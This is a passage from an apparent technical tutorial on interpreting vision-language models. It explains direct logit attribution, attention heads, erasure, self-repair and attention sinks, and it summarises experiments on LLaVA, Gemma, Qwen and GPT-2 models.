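In LLaVA-NeXT, the image-favouring heads gave about 60% of their attention at the last position to image tokens, compared with 28% for the knowledge-favouring heads and an average of 22% over all heads. In Gemma 3, the figures were 52%, 25% and 22%. Ortu and colleagues selected both groups of heads by their outputs, so the difference in attention is a separate finding. This difference suggests that at least part of the visual information travels directly from the image positions to the last position in late layers.

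To find out which parts of the picture mattered, they zeroed the image tokens for the patches that received the most attention from the image-favouring heads. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing the top 10% to 30% of patches sharply increased factual accuracy, which eventually levelled off at around 80%. Removing patches chosen by gradients, which measure how sensitive the image word's logit is to small changes in each image token, had a smaller effect, and removing the same number of random patches changed little.

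This experiment tests the regions more directly than the heads, because zeroing the sun's image tokens stops every head from reading them, not just the selected ones. The rise in factual accuracy therefore shows that the model needs those patches to favour "sun". The separate intervention on attention shows that the selected heads can change the outcome. Neither test measures how much of the patches' information passes through those heads.

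The researchers also measured how closely the attention maps matched the unusual objects. In 20 random pictures, they outlined the object with an image-segmentation model, then divided the average attention on patches inside the outline by the average attention on patches outside it. A ratio of 1 means no preference for the object. For gradients, they computed the same ratio from gradient sizes.

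| Median ratio, object to background | Gemma 3 | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| Image-favouring heads | 4.41 | 2.05 |
| Gradients | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| Random heads | 0.92 | 1.09 |

In Gemma 3, the image-favouring heads highlighted the object much more clearly than gradients did. But the middle half of their object-to-background ratios ran from 1.09 to 7.85, so in about a quarter of the pictures the heads highlighted the object only slightly more than the background, if at all. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads' advantage over gradients was statistically significant but small. These figures come from only 20 pictures, so the comparison is rough.

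The order of the steps matters for how we read these maps. Ortu and colleagues first chose heads by their outputs, then changed those heads to confirm that they affect the prediction, and only then examined where they attend. Under those conditions, the heads' attention helped locate the relevant object, while that of random heads did not. The study does not show that a head's attention map is reliable merely because the head attends to the object. The researchers did not test contribution maps, so we don't know whether including the value-output vectors would have located the objects better.

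Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens can distort what an intermediate vector means, and that comparing a single pair of words simplifies the range of answers a model might give. Their method doesn't cover contributions from the vision encoder or the full role of the MLP layers. Both models encode the picture separately before passing it to the language model, so the findings may not apply to models that combine image and text earlier.

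### When a caption contradicts the picture

A picture can also conflict with text in the prompt. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models to report either what the picture showed or what the caption said. Both candidate answers are in the input, so heads have to bring both to the answer position, and stored knowledge doesn't make either answer more likely.

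Hua and colleagues searched for influential heads in Qwen2.5-VL by multiplying one head's output at the last position by numbers from −10 to 10. They found that some heads promote the picture's content whatever the question, and others promote the caption's content. A third kind, which they call router heads, promotes whichever source the question asks about. The table gives accuracy on Pascal VOC, the dataset they used to find the heads, after they multiplied one head's output by 10.

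| Head changed | Asked about the picture | Asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Image promotion head | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| Caption promotion head | 73.5% | 96.3% |

The router head also helped on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures where Qwen2.5-VL tends to follow the caption, the head raised accuracy on questions about the picture from 34.5% to 44.5%. It was less reliable on a dataset of bird colours, where accuracy on questions about the caption fell from 78.1% to 73.2%.

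The router head is in layer 11 of a 28-layer model. Like the content gatherer heads in Chinchilla, it may work mainly by changing what later heads read, in which case its own DLA score could be close to zero. Hua and colleagues did not change any MLP layers, so their results don't show whether MLP layers matter less than heads in this kind of conflict.

### How the preference changes through the layers

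Golovanevsky and colleagues used Visual CounterFact to compare questions about the image with questions about general knowledge. For a picture of a blue strawberry, the correct answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is "blue", and the correct answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is "red". LLaVA-NeXT answered 82% of the colour questions about the image correctly, but only 38% of those about general knowledge. It answered 84% of the general-knowledge questions correctly when the pictures showed the usual colours, so the unusual pictures evidently influenced answers that should have come from general knowledge.

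The researchers applied the logit lens to the whole residual stream and found that the answer from stored knowledge tended to score higher at first, with the answer from the image overtaking it in the middle to late layers. For colour questions about "most" objects, the lead changed at least once in 58% of cases in LLaVA-NeXT, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro, a VLM from DeepSeek. The late switch that Ortu and colleagues' results might suggest is therefore common in LLaVA-NeXT, one of the two models they studied, but much rarer in some others.

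Golovanevsky and colleagues then recorded the last position's vectors at the MLP layers for both questions and averaged the difference over the dataset. Adding this average difference to the residual stream in layers 16 to 19 of LLaVA-NeXT switched 89.9% of the targeted colour answers from the stored colour to the one in the picture. The reverse switch worked in 57.2% of cases and needed a wider range of layers.

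The added vectors also changed where the model attended. Replacing "most" with "this" in the question raised LLaVA-NeXT's attention to image tokens by 13%, and the added vectors had a much stronger effect. The researchers measured the difference at the MLP layers, but part of its influence probably came from later heads that attended more to the image. The method's success therefore doesn't show that MLP layers determine whether the model answers from the image or from stored knowledge.

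### Removing heads and MLP layers under conflict

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) compares attention heads and MLP layers more directly. It uses activation patching to select a small set of heads that promote an answer from stored knowledge, then removes the whole set. Across the models studied, this flipped 68% to 96% of the answers based on stored knowledge, while most answers based on the image stayed the same. Removing selected MLP layers flipped 11% to 74% of the knowledge-based answers and at most 1.4% of the image-based ones.

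The study interprets the MLP layers as amplifiers of stored knowledge that act after heads have selected the source, but the strength of the evidence varies by model. In LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma, removing MLP layers flipped at most 23.8% of knowledge-based answers, which agrees with the weak MLP effect that Ortu and colleagues observed in LLaVA-NeXT. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing MLP layers flipped 74.0%, compared with 84.9% for heads, so an analysis of heads alone would miss much of what affects that model's answers.

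Picture-based answers may have survived because visual information reaches the answer position through many heads, so removing a few makes little difference. This would also explain why the POPE scores did not change. But when the study used a different contrast, removing the promoting heads flipped between 1.8% and 40.6% of picture-based answers. The upper end of that range suggests that some models depend on particular heads for visual information.

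### Finding neurons that depend on important heads

None of these studies breaks down an MLP layer's output by neuron. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) do so in *From Heads to Neurons*, using a method called HONES that also takes the heads' contributions into account. They tested it on ordinary questions and other visual tasks, but not on deliberate conflicts between the image and stored knowledge.

HONES first replaces each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measures how much the model's performance falls. It keeps the 30 most important heads in LLaVA-1.5 and the 25 most important in Qwen2.5-VL. It then estimates each neuron's direct contribution to the answer as the neuron's activation times the dot product of its output vector with the answer's unembedding vector. It repeats this calculation with each important head replaced in turn. A neuron ranks high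 if its contribution falls when important heads are replaced. The formula leaves out normalisation and doesn't compare the answer with a rival, so a neuron that raises many possible answers equally can also rank high.

To compare methods, Wang and colleagues switched off the top 1% of neurons from each ranking, about 3,500 in LLaVA-1.5, and measured the relative drop in accuracy on visual questions.

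| How the neurons were chosen | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.85% | 2.45% |
| DLA | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| HONES without the head step | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| HONES with random heads | 9.7% | 13.0% |
| Log probability increase | 16.5% | 19.4% |
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |

For LLaVA-1.5, the 27.3% drop is relative, with accuracy falling from 65.2% to 47.4%. The neurons DLA found mattered much more than random ones, but neurons whose contributions depended on important heads mattered even more. Replacing random heads instead of important ones removed most of that advantage. These results are consistent with many useful neurons processing information from particular heads. They don't show whether that information came from the picture or the question, or whether the neurons added stored knowledge to it.

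Part of the drop could also reflect general damage to the model. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* reports that removing as few as four well-chosen neurons can make LLaVA-1.5 collapse. Wang and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. When they switched off only the neurons that ranked in the top 1% for visual questions but not for any of their three other tasks, accuracy on visual questions fell by 5.9% in LLaVA-1.5 and 14.8% in Qwen2.5-VL, while performance on the other tasks fell by at most 2.1%. These drops are much smaller than those in the table because this test spared the neurons that visual questions share with other tasks.

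## Effects that direct logit attribution leaves out

A DLA score measures only what a component's output adds directly to the logit, with the later components' outputs, the final scale and the attention weights fixed at their values from one run. For the photograph of the brown dog and the orange pillow, head A's score of 1.6 therefore doesn't measure how much the answer depends on head A. A head with a score near zero could matter just as much.

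### Contributions through later components

Suppose head D, in an earlier layer than head A, adds only 0.05 to the logit difference between "brown" and "orange", but writes a vector that head A uses in its query to find the dog. Without head D, head A's attention weight on the dog patches falls from 0.30 to 0.06, and the lost weight moves to the pillow. Head A then contributes about 0.4 instead of 1.6. Removing head D would therefore lower the logit difference from 2.4 to about 1.2, even though DLA ranks head D among hundreds of negligible heads.

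The content gatherer heads in Chinchilla influence the answer in this way. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a case in which the direct contribution is exactly zero. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, a text that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". One group of heads had marked the first "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt", and heads at the end of the text used information like this to find the name and copy it. The marking heads write at an earlier position, so they add nothing directly to the answer's logit. But when the researchers removed the signal for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

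A model can also choose an answer in one set of layers and capitalise it in later ones, so the heads that choose the answer affect the output indirectly. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model with 40 layers. Around the middle layers, the probability of the lower-case answer, such as "wood", rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. It then fell back to near zero, while the capitalised "Wood" that the model wrote became likely in later layers. A DLA for "Wood" may give too little credit to heads that wrote "wood", because the two tokens have different unembedding vectors. A second attribution for "wood" against "metal" would show the earlier stage and takes little extra computation.

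To measure indirect effects in general, one has to change a head's output and let the later layers recompute theirs. Path patching isolates one route by passing the changed output to only one later component, such as head A's query. Each route needs its own run, so it makes sense to start from the heads with high DLA scores and work backwards.

### Erasure

A component can also get a high score for a vector that a later component removes. Elhage and colleagues had seen only hints of this. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, demonstrated it in GELU-4L, a text-only model from 2022 with four layers. To follow a head's output $b$ through the model, they used the projection ratio

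$$\mathrm{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{b \cdot b},$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the stream still contains all of $b$, and 0 means that nothing is left in that direction. If $x$ is instead another component's output, a negative ratio means that this component writes against $b$.

Across 300 samples of training text, the ratio for one head in the first layer stayed close to 1 through the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's output. To check that the six heads were responding to that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the vectors those heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

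Erasure produces DLA scores that largely cancel each other. Janiak and colleagues measured the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 texts. For the six heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on the first head. The six heads' scores had a correlation of −0.702 with the first head's score and cancelled about 61% of it on average.

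In the dog example, an early head E might add 0.8 to the logit difference, and a later head F might read E's output and add −0.7. Under DLA, head E would appear to support "brown" and head F to oppose it. But removing head E would also remove head F's response, so the logit difference would fall by only 0.1. Both heads' contributions could be part of the +0.2 for "all other heads".

Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts around tokens that the first head's output happened to favour. One prompt, about a cupboard, ended "either on the top or on the", and the model's logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than for "top". DLA attributed part of this difference to the first head. When the researchers fed the heads unrelated text, the first head's score stayed the same, while the scores of four other high-scoring heads changed sharply. So the first head's contribution to "bottom" did not depend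 on the prompt.

This last test alone doesn't demonstrate erasure, because a head with a constant output would give the same result even if no later head removed that output. The researchers also chose the tokens to get misleading scores, so we can't tell from these prompts how often the problem occurs. They acknowledge that they studied only one head in one small model.

One recommendation is to average DLA scores over prompts with different answers and also use activation patching. Averaging reduces the effect of a constant output, which will favour the right answer in some prompts and the wrong one in others. It would not help with a set of photographs in which every dog is brown. The projection ratio for each high-scoring head is a more direct check and needs only vectors from the same run. But a low ratio can also arise when a third component causes both outputs, so confirming erasure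 requires changing the first head's output and checking whether the later output changes.

### Self-repair

Suppose we remove head A and let the later layers run again. If nothing else changed, the logit difference would fall from 2.4 to 0.8, but it falls only to 1.7. The rest of the model has made up 0.9. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this self-repair and define it as the change in the output minus the change in the removed head's direct effect:

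$$-0.7 - (-1.6) = 0.9.$$

They divide it among later heads, later MLP layers and normalisation. The invented numbers below show a possible division for head A, with each component's score measured at the original scale.

| Component | Before | Without head A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +1.6 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Head B | +0.9 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| All other heads | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| MLP layers | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
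| Starting embedding | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Change of scale | | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.7 | −0.7 |

Rushing and Nanda tested text-only models released between 2019 and 2023, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. On the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was highest, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, meaning that the model made up for some of the lost contribution. The amount varied widely from token to token, from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. When it was more, replacing a helpful head's output raised the correct token's logit.

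Normalisation can cause self-repair without any response from other components. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. In each layer of a Pythia model, the attention heads and the MLP run in parallel, so no component takes the output of the last layer's heads as input before the final normalisation. For one such head in Pythia-160M, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text lowered the divisor on 91% of the tokens tested. Replacing it with the head's average output lowered the divisor on 99%, and replacing it with zero lowered it on all of them.

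They estimate normalisation's contribution at about 30%, but the paper is inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. It describes the figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect, and in another as an upper limit on the average share of self-repair. They advise treating the estimate as rough.

MLP layers can compensate for a removed attention head through a mechanism that Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. If a neuron normally subtracts part of what a head wrote, removing the head also removes the subtraction. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt, so there is no fixed set to switch off. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

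Other heads can also take over. In GPT-2 small, when researchers remove the main heads that copy "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John, backup heads in later layers copy the name instead. Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main heads normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names. This is consistent with their tentative idea that the main heads cancel a signal that the task still needs doing. They also note that heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be subject to self-repair, which is evidence against a general rule of this kind.

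Because of self-repair, the effect of removing a head can't replace its DLA score. Head A contributed 1.6 to the logit difference in the original run, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.7. Reporting both numbers, with a breakdown like the one in the table, shows where the compensation came from. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the normalisation scale fixed during the removal, not replacing the head's output with zero, and using path patching.

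### Models without normalisation

Another approach is to change the model so that the scale no longer depends on the input. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this with all four sizes of GPT-2, a text-only family from 2019 with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the variable divisor in each normalisation step with a fixed number, one step at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement. On filtered test text, the loss (a measure of prediction error) was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparable model with normalisation. But on unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss was 130 instead of about 2.4, because its predictions were badly wrong on very few samples.

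The researchers then compared each head's DLA score with its true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 small, and zero in the version without normalisation.

The 49% applies to the logit of a single token, and the error in a logit difference can be much smaller. In the dog example, head A adds 2.1 to the logit of 14.4 for "brown". Removing the head leaves 12.3, but it also makes the final vector 5% shorter, and rescaling then raises the logit to 12.9. The true direct effect is therefore about 1.5, and the DLA score is more than 40% too high. For the logit difference, the same rescaling adds only 0.04, so the error is under 3%. Rescaling adds less to the difference because less remains to be rescaled, since much of a single logit is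 usually common to the answer and its rival and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Rushing and Nanda's 30% also comes from single logits, although they first subtract the vocabulary's average logit.

Some components affect the logits mainly by changing the normalisation scale. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium, which have long output vectors and affect all logits about equally. Their DLA scores for a logit difference should therefore be close to zero. Replacing any one neuron's activation with its average increased the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without normalisation. The models without normalisation were also overconfident, which the researchers attribute only partly to these neurons no longer working.

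Without normalisation, DLA gives the exact direct effect, but later components can still use, erase or compensate for a head's output. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, and found that removing normalisation did not improve it. They worked only with GPT-2 and warn that the altered models' internals are similar but not identical to the originals', so an exact attribution in an altered model is only indirect evidence about the original.

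### Image information that passes through the question

The word "dog" in the question comes after the image, so heads at that position can copy the dog's colour from the image tokens. Head B, at the answer position, might then get "brown" from the "dog" position. If 0.85 of its 0.9 contribution came from that position, a contribution map drawn only over the photograph would show almost nothing, even though the information came from the photograph.

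Zhang and colleagues tested for this route with attention knockout, which stops chosen positions from attending to chosen tokens. They used about 920 examples of each of six types of question about everyday photographs, and kept those that the model answered correctly. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they cut one kind of connection at a time across windows of nine neighbouring layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

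| Connection cut | Where the effect was largest | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question tokens to image | Layers 0–4 | About −60% on average |
| Question tokens to image | Around layer 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for two |
| Answer position to question | Middle layers | Up to about −30% |
| Answer position to image | No clear peak | Negligible for five question types, slight for one |

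When Zhang and colleagues cut only some of the image tokens off from the question, patches outside the relevant objects mattered most in the early layers, and patches on the objects mattered most around layer 10. They conclude that general information about the picture reaches the question tokens first, followed by details of the relevant objects, and that the result then passes from the question tokens to the answer position. They found a similar pattern in three other LLaVA models.

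Zhang and colleagues found a large effect when they blocked the connection from question to image in every head of nine layers and at every question token. In the NOTICE experiment, no single head at the answer word in the question made much difference. These results are compatible if many heads carry the information together.

Neo and colleagues found more evidence for a direct route. They gave 100 questions, such as "What is on the bed?", to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and blocked attention from the last position to the object's image tokens and their immediate neighbours. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 left 82% of the original accuracy, and blocking it in all layers left 67%. Blocking the last position's attention to the rest of the image in layers 1 to 10 left 88%.

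A third of the correct answers therefore depended on direct access to the object's tokens. But when Neo and colleagues replaced the same tokens with an average token, so that no position could attend to the originals, 87% of the correct answers became wrong. The gap suggests that much of the information reached the answer through other positions. They didn't block attention from the question to the image, so their experiment doesn't show how much of that information went through the question tokens.

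The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types contain the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", so the model can gather evidence at those words. The question type with a slight direct effect was open-ended, like Neo and colleagues' questions. For their main results, Zhang and colleagues also cut the direct connection in only nine layers at a time, so other layers could still have supplied the information. However, they report similar trends with other window sizes.

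Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied longer replies in InternVL2-76B, a 2024 model with 80 layers. They asked it to describe 80 photographs and compared the objects in each description with those in the model's original description. They used the F1 score, which falls when a description leaves out objects or adds new ones. Even when a description was essentially intact, the score reached only about 0.8, because the language model used as judge did not identify objects consistently.

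When the reply tokens couldn't attend to the image, the F1 score was still 0.4. The model named prominent objects but missed details such as a bagel beneath a pigeon. It could have got information about the picture only through the tokens of the request, "describe the image". When those tokens couldn't attend to the image but the reply tokens still could, the score was zero. In the published examples, the model apologised or said it had no access to an image, so the block may have removed the signal that there was a picture to describe. The zero score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that all visual information must pass through the request.

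When the model could access the image only in layers 20 to 40, it scored 0.75 to 0.81, close to normal. These layers are a quarter to halfway through the model, as is layer 10 of 40 in Zhang and colleagues' results. But the early layers, which had the largest effect in LLaVA-1.5-13B, were not essential here. Differences in task and model could explain this, so neither set of layers is a safe default for another VLM.

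Including text tokens in the contribution map at least reveals when a head draws on the question. We can then repeat the attribution at the word that contributes most. If a component earlier in the model wrote $c$ at position $p$, and a head at the answer position reads that position, the part of the head's contribution that comes from $c$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_p\,(\hat{u}_{\text{brown}} - \hat{u}_{\text{orange}}) \cdot W_O W_V (g_h \odot c)}{\sigma_p\,\sigma_T},$$

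where $g_h$ and $\sigma_p$ are the constants and the scale of the normalisation before the head. Adding this up over all earlier components gives the head's whole contribution from position $p$. In the example, it could identify the heads that wrote the dog's colour at the word "dog", and splitting those heads' outputs by position would lead back to the image. VTRACE adds up many such routes automatically, but with a different measure of influence. Like DLA, the formula covers only direct steps, so knockout is still needed to test whether the answer depends on the route.

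### Why a head attended to a region

Every formula in this chain takes the attention weights as given, so DLA can show that head A copied "brown" from the dog patches but not why the head attended to them. In a photograph of two dogs, a model might correctly copy the colour of whichever dog it attended to, so the most important part of the explanation would be why it attended to that dog.

Kamath and colleagues address this by splitting the attention score, the number for each position before softmax turns the scores into weights. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If the vector at the current position is a sum of parts $a_i$, and the vector at position $p$ is a sum of parts $b_j$, then

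$$q \cdot k_p = \sum_i \sum_j (W_Q a_i) \cdot (W_K b_j).$$

The parts include the features, a constant term and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, all adjusted for the normalisation before the head. In the dog example, one large term might pair the feature "the question is about a dog" at the answer position with the feature "dog" at an image token.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", but "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". In both cases, information from "banana" influenced the answer, but through different heads. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of "concordance" heads and lowered those of "discordance" heads, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. The researchers then kept the word "yellow" but weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries. Attention shifted from the concordance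 heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Tracing only what the heads copied would have missed the comparison between colour and fruit.

Self-repair complicates these experiments too. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene in 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they had to intervene in fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads start attending to the name when earlier ones stop.

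The method also doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the weight depends on the scores of all other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores, but they have no automatic way to find the important pairs that keep a head from attending elsewhere. A comparison between two positions avoids part of this problem. From the definition of softmax,

$$\log \frac{\alpha_p}{\alpha_{p'}} = \frac{q \cdot (k_p - k_{p'})}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

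If head A gives one pillow patch a weight of 0.02 and one dog patch a weight of 0.01, the natural logarithm of their ratio is 0.69, which we can split into pairs of parts. Anything that raises both patches' scores equally cancels out, as it does in a logit difference.

The feature method needs autoencoders trained on the layers being studied, and Kamath and colleagues tested it only on text. For an open-weight VLM without autoencoders, one can use the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers as the parts $a_i$ and $b_j$. These parts are harder to interpret than features, and a single score can involve hundreds of thousands of pairs. But they could show that head D supplied the part of head A's query that matched the dog.

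## Why attention to an object does not show that the head uses it

Suppose a heat map for the photograph of the brown dog and the orange pillow shows that head C puts 0.80 of its attention on the dog. (This is not the head C from the earlier comparison of rival words.) Head C adds only 0.02 to the logit difference of 2.4 between "brown" and "orange", whereas head A adds 1.50 from the dog patches with just 0.30 of its attention on them. Head C's high attention to the dog therefore does not show that the model answers "brown" partly because head C read the dog's colour.

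A head uses the dog for this answer if the dog's appearance affects what the head writes and that output affects the answer. The attention weight does not establish either condition, because it shows only that the dog patches' value-output vectors have a combined weight of 0.80 in the average that head C writes. A contribution map multiplies each patch's attention weight by its score, so it also measures those vectors' direct contributions to the logits, but it leaves out their effects on later components.

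In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain the predictions of small text models, most of them recurrent networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. These results don't show that the weights the model computed were irrelevant to its prediction. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero from largest to smallest and counted how many they had to remove before the model's decision changed. Removing weights in an order based on gradients often changed the decision after fewer removals, so attention was an imperfect guide to importance, though not a useless one. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* that choosing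 weights separately for each example reveals little about a trained model, because its attention weights depend on its other parts. They instead trained models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, and found that the original weights helped a simpler model more than the imitators' weights did. This showed that learned attention contains information about the task, but not that it identifies the words behind a particular decision.

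### What head C might be doing

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head attends somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute. Head C's value-output vectors for the dog patches may be very short. If so, the head adds little to the residual stream, so it has little effect on the logits and probably little effect on the later components that read from the stream.

Head C might also write a long vector that encodes the dog's species or posture. That vector could matter a great deal for "What animal is this?" but barely change the difference between the logits of "brown" and "orange". Or the head could add 1.42 to the logit of "brown" and 1.40 to that of "orange". It would be wrong to call the head unused in that case, because it would help make the answer a colour, though it would do little to decide which one.

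A total of 0.02 can also be the sum of large contributions that nearly cancel. If the dog wears an orange collar, the patches on its coat might contribute 0.60 and those on the collar −0.58. Head C would then be reading colour from the whole dog, and the total would depend on how much of its attention went to the collar.

A token may not describe the part of the image it sits on, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. A token on the dog may describe the whole room, and a token on the floor may hold information about the dog. But when Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens on and next to an object, most of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers became wrong, so those answers evidently depended on tokens in that area. Location is therefore a reasonable first guess about content for a whole object, but it is much less reliable for a single patch.

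Finally, later components may read what head C writes, just as head A needed head D's output to find the dog. In that case, the model does use what head C reads from the dog, even though head C's direct contribution is small.

The following table lists observations that would help distinguish these possibilities. It also includes attention sinks, which are tokens that receive heavy attention but carry little information for the task.

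| Possible explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Head C writes almost nothing | Its output is far shorter than the outputs of most other heads in its layer |
| It copies something other than colour | Its output is long, and its contribution is large for another pair of words, such as "dog" and "cat" |
| Its contributions cancel | A signed contribution map shows large positive and negative values on the dog |
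| It attends to a sink | Most of the 0.80 falls on one or two patches and stays there when the question is about the pillow |
| The dog patches hold information from elsewhere | Recolouring only the pillow changes the value-output vectors at the dog patches |
| Later components read its output | Replacing the output and recomputing later layers changes the logit difference by much more than 0.02 |

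More than one explanation can be true at once. A sink on the dog, for example, would probably also have a short value-output vector.

A single intervention can test both parts of the definition of use. We run the model on an edited photograph in which the dog is black, and record the part of head C's output that comes from the dog patches. We then replace the same part in the original run with this recorded output, keeping head C's attention weights fixed, and let the later layers recompute their outputs. If "brown" becomes less likely relative to "black", the head was passing on information about the dog's colour, and the model was using it.

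Suppose the replacement lowers the logit difference between "brown" and "black" by 0.60, but lowers head C's direct contribution to it by only 0.05. Most of the effect then passes through later components or the final scale. If the logit difference did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, because other heads may carry the same information or compensate for the replacement.

### Attention sinks among the image tokens

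Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, studied image tokens that receive heavy attention although they are unrelated to the word the model is processing. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same irrelevant patches received heavy attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup". This suggested that the patches' own vectors, not the question, caused the attention.

The researchers found that these vectors have extremely large values in two coordinates, 1415 and 2533. The start-of-sequence token, a familiar sink in text-only models, has large values in the same coordinates. So do the sinks in Llama 2, which LLaVA's language model is based on. The pattern therefore seems to come from the language model's original training on text.

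To identify sinks, they compare the larger of the two values with the typical size of the vector's coordinates:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the root mean square, as in the normalisation step. A token counts as a sink in a given layer if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20 for the vector entering that layer. The vector has 4,096 coordinates, so at this threshold a single coordinate accounts for almost 10% of the vector's squared length, 400 times an equal share. The threshold comes from a plot of 100 questions in which the heavily attended image tokens fell into two clear groups. Other language models have different sink coordinates, such as 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

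Kang and colleagues then used attention knockout to stop all text tokens from attending to the image sinks, and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, the benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. Performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. They report the comparison as a chart, without exact figures.

The random control isn't fully comparable to the sink condition because the researchers drew new random tokens in every layer, whereas sinks appear in the early layers and persist to the end. The random condition therefore probably affected many more distinct patches. The researchers acknowledge this inconsistency and caution that forcing attention weights to zero can put the model in a state it would not normally reach. The main result, that the model could do without direct access to the sinks on these questions, depends less on the random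 control.

A second measurement, the length of each image token's value-output vector multiplied by its attention weight, supports the same conclusion. This length was much smaller for sinks than the average for all image tokens, so their high attention weights did not make up for their short value-output vectors. *VisiPruner* also reports that sinks have high attention and small value vectors.

Most sinks lie in the background, but so do most patches. The table gives the share of tokens in the background for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of photographs with object outlines.

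| Tokens | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| All image tokens | 82.9% | 90.5% |

On Pascal VOC, 9.5% of sinks were therefore on an object, compared with 17.1% of all image tokens. So a sink can lie on the dog. If 0.70 of head C's attention fell on one sink on the dog's back and 0.10 on the rest of the dog, the total of 0.80 would look like strong attention to the dog. A patch-by-patch map, or a check of $\phi(x)$ at the brightest patch, would distinguish attention to the sink from attention to the dog.

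Sinks may still affect how a head works. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on all sinks, including those among the text tokens, to the other image tokens. When they did this in every head, LLaVA could no longer produce usable replies and scored zero on all three benchmarks. One possible explanation is that many heads need a place to put attention when they have nothing useful to copy. Moving that attention to informative patches would then make them write vectors that they normally wouldn't. In the knockout experiment, by contrast, the text sinks could still absorb much of the attention taken from the image sinks.

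Some kinds of attention sink may hold useful information, although sinks have low importance on yes/no questions about objects. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo et al., 2026) reports substantial improvements on mathematical, logical and geometric tasks from explicitly using attention sinks that arise in the vision encoder. These may not be the tokens that meet the sink criterion inside LLaVA's language model. The two results are compatible if encoder sinks contain information that the models normally underuse, or that matters mainly for tasks unlike POPE.

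### Inert tokens

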